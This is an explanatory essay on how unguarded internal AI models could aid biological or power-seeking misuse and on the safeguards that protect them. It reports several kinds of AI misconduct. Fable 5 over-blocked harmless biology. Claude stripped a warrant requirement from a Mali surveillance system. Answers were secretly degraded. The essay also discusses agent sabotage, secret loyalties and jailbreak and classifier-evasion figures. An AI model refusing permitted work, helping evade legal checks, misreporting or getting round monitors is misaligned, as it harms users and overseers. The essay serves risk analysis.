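### Contractors hired under false pretences

Someone who couldn't get a job at an AI company could apply to one of its suppliers. Many of the vendors that supplied Anthropic's human-feedback contractors had weak screening. According to the US Justice Department, North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies, mostly to earn money for the regime.

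Nobody knows what share of people would use such a job to plan a mass killing, but the larger the group with access, the more likely it is to include one. Suppose the share is one in 100,000. The Next Web put the number of people with access during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers at roughly 50,000, so the expected number of people who would do this is 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5. If their intentions are independent, there is about a 39% chance that the group includes at least one.

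The table gives the expected number for other rates and smaller groups. The rates are invented, as is the group of 200, which represents a small team that tests dangerous capabilities.

| Share of people who are malicious | 200 people | 10,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

These are numbers of people with bad intentions, not numbers of attacks. If one in a hundred of them also had the skill, materials and patience to carry out an attack, the expected number among 50,000 would fall from 0.5 to 0.005.

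On the other hand, the calculation treats contractors as a random sample of the population, so it may underestimate the number of attackers among them. Someone who wants an unfiltered model has a reason to apply for the job, and a foreign intelligence service could send several applicants. Good screening would reduce that number, but only if it identifies the attackers. Cutting the group from 50,000 people to 200 would reduce the expected number by a factor of 250 even without screening.

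### Stolen keys and stolen weights

Someone who steals an access key can use a model without being vetted, because the key's owner has already been vetted. Anthropic's September report on misuse of its models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole AI access keys while breaking into companies. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview also used a key they weren't supposed to have.

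A key from an organisation with a classifier exemption would be more useful to someone planning a biological attack. Anthropic pays specialist firms to search criminal markets for leaked keys, especially those from exempted organisations. In February, Anthropic considered it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would exploit an exemption by stealing a key or getting approved as a trusted customer.

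Stolen weights would be a much bigger problem than a stolen key, because a company can cancel a key but can't take back a copy of a model. The thief could run the model privately, without filters or logs. A production model would still have its refusal training, but Anthropic says there are many well-known ways around the refusals of most current models. A stolen helpful-only version would hardly refuse at all. In February, Anthropic believed its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it did not claim this for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

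Insiders have stolen AI secrets before. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking hundreds of confidential files while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files concerned chips and data-centre software, not model weights, but he copied them over many months before Google noticed.

The main reason to doubt that any of these people would cause a catastrophe is that the model would only give them advice. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives the company more chances to notice the misuse if someone is monitoring for it. Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and those attacks have caused limited casualties. But so far, few of the people who wanted to kill on a catastrophic scale have had the skill to do it, and better models might supply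 that skill.

### How a company could use a hidden lead

A company that builds a frontier model decides who may use the versions without guardrails and for what. Its leaders don't have to steal access, and the people who would normally investigate misuse work for them.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that unreleased models could give a company far too much power. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether AI models deceive people. The most capable systems exist inside companies before anyone else can use them. Their most profitable use may be AI research itself, because good researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers. Better AI then does better research, so the leading company gets further ahead. It may also stop releasing its best models to protect its lead. Eventually it could have abilities that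 the public and the government don't know about, which Stix and colleagues fear could undermine democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how someone might use a lead like that to take control of a country. People who want to seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, to help them, and those people can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work instead.

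Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI workforces that are loyal to a single leader, and about secret loyalties that a developer could build into systems the army or government later relies on. They also worry about a few people having exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at weapons development, strategic planning or hacking. They consider both heads of state and the leaders of AI companies possible plotters.

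Refusal training would matter more than it does today if software replaced the officials who might have refused an order. The model's refusals would then be one of the few remaining obstacles to carrying out the order, and using a helpful-only model would remove that obstacle.

Both arguments are about AI that is more capable than today's, and what companies have disclosed so far falls well short of it. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of its unreleased Model 2 as only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, and the public knows about the model because Anthropic chose to disclose it. That is very different from a company hiding a large lead, though public disclosures can't rule out that one is doing so.

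Anthropic wrote in its February report that automated research could change the balance of power within and between nations, and that the stakes could be higher than for any other danger it assessed, including biological weapons. It rated the risk as very low at the time because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of that research.

### Would a company want a pathogen?

Neither argument gives a company much reason to want a pathogen. Stix and colleagues explicitly leave misuse out of their paper to concentrate on hidden power and on humans losing control of AI. Davidson and colleagues include weapons, but a contagious disease would be a poor choice for a takeover because it would spread to the plotters' own staff and supporters, and the plotters would presumably want a working country to rule. A company could threaten people with a pathogen instead of releasing it, but that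 would give every government a reason to stop the company.

A chief executive with extreme beliefs might not care about any of this. Such an executive would be a malicious insider with much more authority and much less supervision than a contractor.

The arguments are much stronger for surveillance, hacking and propaganda. Anthropic's September report describes a case involving a government customer and a public model. A Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with Mali's intelligence service, used the model to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part of the system that compiles dossiers on phone numbers. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't shut the system down because it runs on local models.

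A project of that size would once have needed a team of engineers, any of whom might have objected or spoken to a journalist. The project is a small-scale example of the mechanism Davidson and his colleagues describe, and it did not require a secret or helpful-only model.

For pathogens, a company seems more likely to do harm by selling to the wrong customer. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling chemicals to Saddam Hussein's government, which used them to make poison gas. A company with an unguarded model could have the same commercial motive as van Anraat.

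Some businesses already sell covert access to guarded models. Anthropic describes one platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. Its developer knew that customers disliked having their questions blocked, and set the platform up to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. The best reason to doubt that an established AI company would knowingly sell an unguarded model to a weapons programme is probably that it would have much more to lose than a reseller if the sale were discovered. It could more easily sell one by accident if it failed to find out who the customer was.

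### Theft by a government

Governments are the most capable of stealing an unreleased model. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, points out that companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them, and that these systems may be well ahead of public ones in fields such as biotechnology. This makes them a prime target for foreign states, and the paper says the industry's security is probably not good enough to stop a determined one. A state that stole such a model would get it before its release and without its filters.

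There are some signs of interest in such models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended both models for all customers. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) mentions reports that officials were concerned that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. These reports don't confirm a breach, and using a model is very different from having its weights. Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of Mythos 5.

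A state might also get much of what it wanted without stealing weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Anthropic says that seven AI labs based in China have covertly done this to its public models since February. The company's experiments suggest that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology even if few of the copied conversations were about biology. Claude's safeguards don't carry over, so unless the new developer adds its own, the copy is unguarded, though probably weaker than the original. Anthropic doesn't claim that these labs were trying to build weapons.

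### State weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. Anthropic cites this history because most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, the organisation's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after being promoted into an inner circle.

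Secret biological weapons programmes probably still exist. Anthropic cites a 2025 US State Department report as credible evidence of them. The department has concluded that Russia and North Korea both have offensive programmes, though both countries deny it.

The Soviet Union built its programme without any AI, which is also the best reason to doubt that unguarded AI would make a big difference to a state. A government with its own virologists, laboratories and budget needs a model's advice less than anyone else, and it has reasons not to use what it makes, since an epidemic can spread back across the border and the victims may retaliate. In February, Anthropic thought that a catastrophe with a novel weapon would require a well-resourced attempt, a successful design and a release. It considered each step plausible, but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

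Still, a model could save a state's experts a lot of time, and it might help keep a programme secret. Biopreparat had to hide its purpose from thousands of employees, and one of its leaders still defected. With a capable helpful-only model, the inner circle could do more of the planning and analysis itself. It would still need people to run the laboratories, but fewer of them would have to know enough to reveal much if they defected.

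### The five biology cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report gives the best public evidence of how scientists with state connections use AI for sensitive biology. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes five biology cases in detail. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | Connection to a state | What Claude did |
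|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Meant for a military research institute | Classifier blocked the grant application; Claude later edited the project's research papers and reports |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | None reported in detail; a credible institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks |
| How pox viruses evade the immune system | A laboratory associated with a state | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
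| Compounds from animal venoms, with medical aims | A state-supported research programme | Helped build a catalogue and software for designing new compounds |
| Redesigned toxins, largely with medical aims | A national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports |

The first case is the most suspicious. The application suggested that civilian scientists would do the work, but they were going to do it at a military institute. The request came through the platform that diverted refused questions to a competitor. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days, and the research continued. The original proposal was to enhance the virus, but later documents described the changes as a loss of function.

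Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help with vaccines and early warning, and toxins have produced useful medicines. The scientists may not have known why their institutions wanted the results, as happened at Biopreparat.

Some of the suspicious behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used foreign servers, anonymous accounts and resellers, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, so a scientist working on an ordinary cancer drug would have had to do much the same. The researcher in the fifth case asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports, which is harder to explain, though it could be a way of protecting unpublished work.

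Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of states it regards as adversaries. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A few had notable potential for misuse, but Anthropic couldn't tell from the search how many of these were related to weapons.

Press coverage made the misuse look more clear-cut than it was. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the activity in the report to "bad actors". That describes the extortionists fairly, but it goes beyond what Anthropic said about the biologists. "Blocked" is also too strong, because Anthropic banned the accounts only after Claude had helped with most of the projects. The biological classifier barely interfered with the venom and toxin work because Anthropic had designed it mainly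 to keep novices from making known weapons.

All of these people used public models with guardrails. The bird flu researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on the stronger ones would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave only limited help, mostly clerical. A helpful-only version of a stronger model would have removed the restriction to weaker models. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how much damage an unguarded model could do, but they show that scientists at state-linked institutions want better models than they can legally get, and that some will go to considerable trouble to use them.

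The same report suggests that weapons programmes have many uses for AI outside biology. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed.

### Governments that get access legally

A government can also be a paying customer. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, the version it trained to refuse less in classified work, on American secret and top-secret networks. Anthropic doesn't require its biological classifiers there. In February it was willing to serve as many authorised users as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of people have the necessary clearances.

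Only some of those people would ever use it, but that could still be a large number. The US military's GenAI.mil platform, which gives staff access to AI models, already has more than 1.3 million users, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If one person in 100,000 were malicious, a rate invented for illustration, a group that size would include 13 malicious people. People with clearances go through much stricter checks than Anthropic's contractors did, and they can use Claude Gov only from secure locations, but Hanssen and Montes had clearances too.

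A government has good reasons to have such a model. An intelligence analyst trying to work out whether another country has a weapons programme needs answers to questions that a classifier would flag. Claude Gov also isn't a general helpful-only model, though it was willing to help with more than Anthropic intended. In February it was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic considers well below the level at which a model could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology.

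Government customers are now getting stronger models. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that Anthropic also plans to offer Mythos and Opus "on the high side", which usually means classified networks. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced in November that approved government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence, not biology, in a separate, unclassified government cloud.

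Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how agencies use their lawful access to a model, and agencies have broken their own government's rules on biological weapons before. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969 and soon extended the ban to toxins. In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a tiny stock of a lethal toxin despite his orders. There is no sign that the agency planned a large attack, but even the president could not rely on his orders being carried out.

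The biggest known dispute about a government's use of Claude is over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not pathogens. Anthropic refused to drop its objections to those uses and has since been in a legal battle with the Pentagon over its usage restrictions. An American government that wanted to misuse a less restricted model would find it much more useful in those areas than in biology, where it already has its own experts and laboratories.

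## What stands between the internal model and the released one?

Developers add most of their safeguards against dangerous requests when they release a model, so they do little to protect the versions that staff use before then. A member of the public who asks a released model for help with a pathogen has to get past its refusal training and often classifiers, while an employee with a helpful-only version usually faces neither. Preventing misuse of that version depends on the company controlling who can use it, checking what they do, and securing the weights.

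### Filtering the training data

The earliest safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the text a model learns from. If this works, it protects every later version, because even a helpful-only model can't provide information it hasn't learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested the idea by training several small models from scratch. The researchers came from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and the others on versions with dual-use biology removed.

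The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from scientific documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms, so the filter kept them. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all of the remaining 8% or so. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

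The team then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge useful in weapons work. When the test didn't show the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. Filtering was less effective on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where it lowered scores by less than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up.

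The main advantage of filtering was that it lasted. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models learned little from up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, wore off quickly even when the further training had nothing to do with biology.

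This matters for internal versions because Anthropic makes its helpful-only models by retraining production models to refuse less. That retraining wouldn't teach a filtered model the virology it had missed.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to frontier models, which are far larger than the models in the study. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half the questions correctly on a test where guessing would get a quarter right. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology that the filter left in. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if they received it during a conversation, for example from a search tool, and frontier models now search routinely. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one of several safeguards.

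Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from Anthropic's August report about a filter meant to keep transcripts from an experiment on deceptive models out of the company's training data. Staff had misconfigured it, and it let the transcripts through for several generations of models. A biology filter could fail in the same way.

A company that sells help with biology also has a reason not to filter too much, since vaccine researchers need a lot of the virology that filtering would remove. Claude's high scores on virology tests show that it still has plenty of this knowledge after whatever filtering Anthropic does.

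### Limiting and watching internal use

Once a model has dangerous knowledge, the developer can restrict who uses it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and cut how many people and programs had standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. These changes make it harder for outsiders to get in and leave fewer insiders who could misuse a model, but they don't stop a malicious person who needs access for their job. Vetting should catch some of those people, although many of the vendors that screened Anthropic's contractors did it badly.

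After the hacking incidents it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic set stricter rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asked all of them to commit to a list of practices. By default, they should run the model in a sealed environment without internet access and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They should tell the model which targets are off limits and monitor it continuously, so that a person gets an alert and the exercise stops if the model goes beyond those limits.

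These rules are sensible, but they mainly address a model that exceeds its instructions, not a tester who misuses its answers. Anthropic wrote them for cyber evaluations, and its post doesn't include an equivalent list for partners who test biology.

The most relevant internal check on a person's questions is a set of automated systems that look for misuse such as bioweapons development. Anthropic wrote in February that it used these "heavily but not universally on internal traffic". They are separate from the monitors that look for agents deceiving users or sabotaging work. Misuse is harder to detect inside the company than outside it, because the people who test dangerous capabilities ask alarming questions every day. A reviewer can't tell whether a question is part of that work without knowing who was assigned which test.

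By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. That monitoring focuses on actions, such as running code, so ordinary conversations get less attention. Anthropic logs most of the traffic it doesn't monitor. Logs can help investigators after an incident and may deter employees who know about them, but they don't stop an answer from reaching the person who asked.

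Anthropic wants to go much further. Mowshowitz quotes its goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including concerning behaviour by its own staff. Anthropic plans to have this and other measures in place by the time AI can greatly speed up its research. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to achieving all of them, and that they wouldn't be enough even if it did.

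A company could also run its release classifiers on internal traffic. That would stop a curious or malicious employee on most teams and disrupt little work, since few people need to ask a model about pathogens. Teams that measure dangerous capabilities need the classifiers off, so the company has to allow exceptions. The eleven-month gap on the contractors' platforms came from such an exception, which applied to far more people than it should have. Anthropic is now building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, though its post describes them in connection with containing agents, not with biology.

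### Protecting the weights

None of these checks affect someone who has copied the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore divides the protections into a deployment standard, which makes the product harder to misuse, and a security standard, which makes the weights harder to steal.

The security standard takes advantage of the size of the model files. A frontier model's weights can take up several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. At one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy two terabytes in about half an hour. At ten megabytes a second, it would take more than two days, giving the security team much more time to notice. These speeds are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't publish its limits. Since the security effort in the spring, Anthropic's computing clusters have also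 blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

Other controls make it harder to reach the files. A second employee has to approve any request for access to weights. Staff computers run only approved software, logins require a physical security key, and people with special privileges have to sign in again every hour. The most sensitive systems should also reject stolen credentials used from outside an approved network.

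Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It explicitly excludes state-sponsored programmes that target the company, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term that describes a person's access more than their skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them, so a fairly ordinary engineer in the right job would qualify.

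Requiring a second employee's approval should still make theft harder for such an engineer. Mowshowitz points out that the August report kept the same standard even though Anthropic now has more capable models than it did in February. He thinks the standard isn't good enough and that the theft of the unreleased Model 2 would be extremely bad. Anthropic does plan to research security that could withstand the world's best-resourced attackers.

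Weight security should cover the helpful-only version as well as the released one, unlike most of the protections that come later. In its February inventory, Anthropic gave versions derived from a model the same protection level as the original. This matters because a helpful-only version would be the most useful one to steal.

### Refusal training and classifiers at release

Anthropic gives all its commercial models refusal training, but it doesn't rely on that alone for its more capable models, because people have published many ways around it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the safeguards it added for these models. The most important are real-time classifiers, which are language models that can cut off an answer while the main model is writing it.

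A classifier learns what to block from written rules that separate permitted from prohibited content. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution and uses them to produce the classifier's training examples. In 2025 the rules focused on blocking sustained help to novices trying to make known weapons. The company acknowledged that its safeguards would be weaker against someone who needed only a little help, or who pursued a kind of weapon it hadn't focused on.

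Anthropic's policy required the safeguards to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely kinds of misuse, and it admitted that a stricter reading was possible. This standard is defensible because nobody knows how to block every dangerous answer, but a model can meet it and still sometimes help with dangerous requests.

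Before release, Anthropic tested the classifiers on several sets of questions. The classifiers blocked everything from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack, but only 72.3% of SecureBio's virology questions and 64.6% of another set on weapons-related knowledge. The people who wrote those two sets deliberately left out the most dangerous material, which makes the lower figures less worrying.

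### How the classifiers held up against people

Anthropic also ran a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons despite its classifiers. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, but only four of them got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a single approach that worked on most questions and gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

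The challenge also allows a rare direct comparison between a guarded model and a helpful-only one. Anthropic awarded points for details that helpful-only answers usually included. Across the eight questions, answers that passed in the challenge averaged about 4.8 points, while those from helpful-only models averaged about 7.0. People who beat the classifiers therefore got roughly 70% of the detail that an employee could have got by asking a helpful-only model.

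That probably exaggerates the difference, because participants moved on to the next question once they had a passing answer. Participants averaged higher than the helpful-only model on one of the eight questions (4.8 against 4.4), although Anthropic says the helpful-only scores were "consistently much higher". Even so, the classifiers made dangerous help slower to get and usually less complete.

Anthropic's products use smaller classifiers than the ones in the challenge, designed to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that this might make them easier to beat. In the company's own test on a collection of past attacks, the deployed classifiers blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an earlier, heavily tested version. Outside testers still get prohibited answers from public models, at rates that vary widely by model.

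### Finding and fixing what gets through

A classifier has to decide almost instantly, or users will notice the delay. In 2025, Anthropic therefore planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards to find attacks that had worked. By February 2026, it had made this a lower priority because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on.

Customers' privacy also limits later review. Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their conversations, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that eligible customers could use the model without Anthropic keeping their data. Later in the autumn, Anthropic plans to offer a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and it says this system will still be very good at preventing misuse. In the meantime, Anthropic will have fewer conversations to review if it discovers a weakness.

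Anthropic also pays people to find jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. In 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions in a field. By February 2026 the maximum was $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and work on a separate version of the model, where Anthropic can watch their attempts and use them to train its classifiers.

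The current maximum comes to $900 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. That should persuade many skilled people to report what they find, but not those who want to use the jailbreak or have a buyer willing to pay more. The programme also tests only eight fixed biology questions, so it could miss weaknesses that show up on others.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can generate many variations of it and retrain the classifier to recognise them. In one experiment, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though getting it into the product could take days. False alarms on a set of harmless advanced biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could fix that with more harmless examples, but such repairs can gradually make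 a model less useful to biologists.

With all these measures in place, Anthropic still expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available about one day in every five to ten, or less often. The gaps between those days would seriously hinder a novice who needs months of advice, but someone with a single difficult question could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available.

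Anthropic wrote in the same report that a failure of its output classifiers would be worse than a day with a working jailbreak, and that it expected such failures to be rare. The contractor gap began that month. The company had also said it would test whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products, but it overlooked the contractors' platforms in its February assessment.

### Exemptions for trusted users

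Some customers need answers that the classifiers would block. Before exempting them, Anthropic looks at whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. Exempted customers still use a model with refusal training.

The 2025 report relies on continuing to monitor trusted customers after approving them, but that doesn't happen everywhere. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it didn't monitor the use of Claude Gov, the version for classified American networks, so the government would have to catch any misuse there. For those users, the vetting behind a security clearance largely replaces the classifiers used for the public.

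### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's safeguards at release are broadly similar to Anthropic's. ChatGPT Agent was the first product OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI has since also written rules for internal use, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

When a model reaches one of the "critical capability levels" in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the framework calls for stronger security around the weights and for measures against misuse before release. In a 2025 model card that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Google warned that within a few months, new versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the level for helping novices cause harm. That September, Google extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

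Both companies therefore accept that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it. But their rules for internal use seem to focus more on models acting on their own or speeding up AI research than on an employee asking a helpful-only version how to make a weapon.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, show how much of a product's caution can come from software around the model. The two are the same model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.1 versions. Mythos is available only by invitation, according to ai.rud.is.

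If a student had asked Fable 5 how vaccines work when the model first came out, a classifier would probably have sent the question to a less capable Claude model, which would have answered it. Since August, Fable 5 would normally answer the question itself.

If a professional virologist asked how a virus enters cells, the question would probably still go to the weaker model, currently Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5 might answer it if Anthropic had approved the scientist for more permissive biology safeguards. The weights could have produced the same answer in both products, so the difference is whether the scientist's account has that approval.

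If somebody plainly asks for help making a pathogen for an attack, Fable's classifier should again step in, and Opus 5 should refuse. Mythos should refuse too, even for a user with relaxed classifiers, because it was trained to refuse. A helpful-only version of the same model would probably try to help.

Anthropic can therefore turn Fable into Mythos for a particular user by changing settings, without retraining. This makes it easy to give vetted scientists more access, but a wrong setting can also remove a safeguard instantly. Producing a helpful-only version takes deliberate training, so it is much less likely to happen by accident. The main accidental risk with helpful-only versions is that the wrong person is given access to one that already exists.

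Users see a notice when Fable's classifiers intervene. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with another restriction at launch, meant to limit the model's help with some AI research. Fable still answered those requests, but Anthropic made the answers less effective without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse.

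Anthropic was right to make the biology blocks visible. A visible block lets a scientist look for help elsewhere or apply for an exemption. A hidden one would give an attacker less information about where the limits are, but it could leave a doctor or vaccine researcher relying on a deliberately bad answer.

### Blocking legitimate biology

Fable 5 initially blocked far more biology queries than it needed to. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes stop harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked".

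Users soon complained about the blocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the classifiers and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocking became a running joke, and one person said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

In its defence, Anthropic says useful and dangerous biology are often hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic thought Fable could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company started with a crude one and let people use the model for everything else.

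In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one that blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now help many more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and give healthcare workers more support.

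The new classifier would block about 15 of every 100 biology requests that the old one would have blocked. That figure doesn't show how many of the 15 are harmless, or whether dangerous requests now get through more often. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no error rate for them. The old classifier blocked so many requests that most of the reduction could easily have come from harmless questions.

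Professional biologists gained the least. Fable still redirects requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admits that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". These scientists have the most to gain from a better model, but their questions are also the hardest to tell apart from an attacker's.

Anthropic's answer is to check who is asking as well as what they ask. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September, Anthropic also mentioned a biology access programme developed with the US government, which may be the same one.

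This is a better long-term solution than using a classifier to infer a stranger's intentions. It gives more people access to a less guarded model, so the vetting has to be good. But blocking too much is also risky. Some scientists have already used resellers that send refused questions to a competitor's model, where Anthropic can't see the questions or stop the answers.

### The layers an internal version lacks

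The table compares the two products with a helpful-only version that a company uses for dangerous-capability tests.

| Safeguard | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Whatever Anthropic applied | Same as Fable | Same as the model it comes from |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Mostly undone |
| Biology classifiers | Yes, and broad | More permissive for approved scientists | Off when the test requires it |
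| Limits on who can use it | Open to the public | Approved users | Selected staff and testers |
| Review of conversations | Limited | Limited | Partial |
| Rewards for finding jailbreaks | Yes, as part of testing the classifiers | Less relevant where classifiers are relaxed | Not relevant, since it already answers |
| Weight security | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Should match the original model |

A helpful-only version keeps any protection it got from data filtering, and its weights should be as hard to steal as the released model's. But it lacks refusals and classifiers, the two safeguards that act when someone makes a dangerous request. Bug bounties and rapid repairs don't make up for this, because they exist to keep those two safeguards working.

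A company can't put those safeguards back without spoiling the tests, but it can make the internal model harder to misuse. It could grant access only for the duration of a particular test, record every conversation, and have someone outside the testing team compare the questions with the test plan. It could also require a second person's approval to use the model, as Anthropic already does for access to weights. These measures would cost little for a team of a few dozen people, and they wouldn't change the model's answers.

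## Does guarding internal models matter if similar models can be downloaded?

Guarding internal models still matters, mostly because the best of them are several months ahead of anything the public can download. It matters less for help that open-weight models already give. Someone who wants basic advice about a known pathogen has little reason to get access to a helpful-only model by stealing it or taking a job at an AI company if they can run a slightly older open-weight model on a rented computer.

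This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do. If a free model gives the same help, an unguarded internal model adds very little risk, even if its answers are alarming.

There is good evidence that free models give a lot of help. In her interview with RAND, Steph Guerra said her team had recently studied a few open-weight models and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra didn't put numbers on either finding, and "quite comparable" models could still be several months behind the frontier.

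Some open-weight models have almost no safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set.

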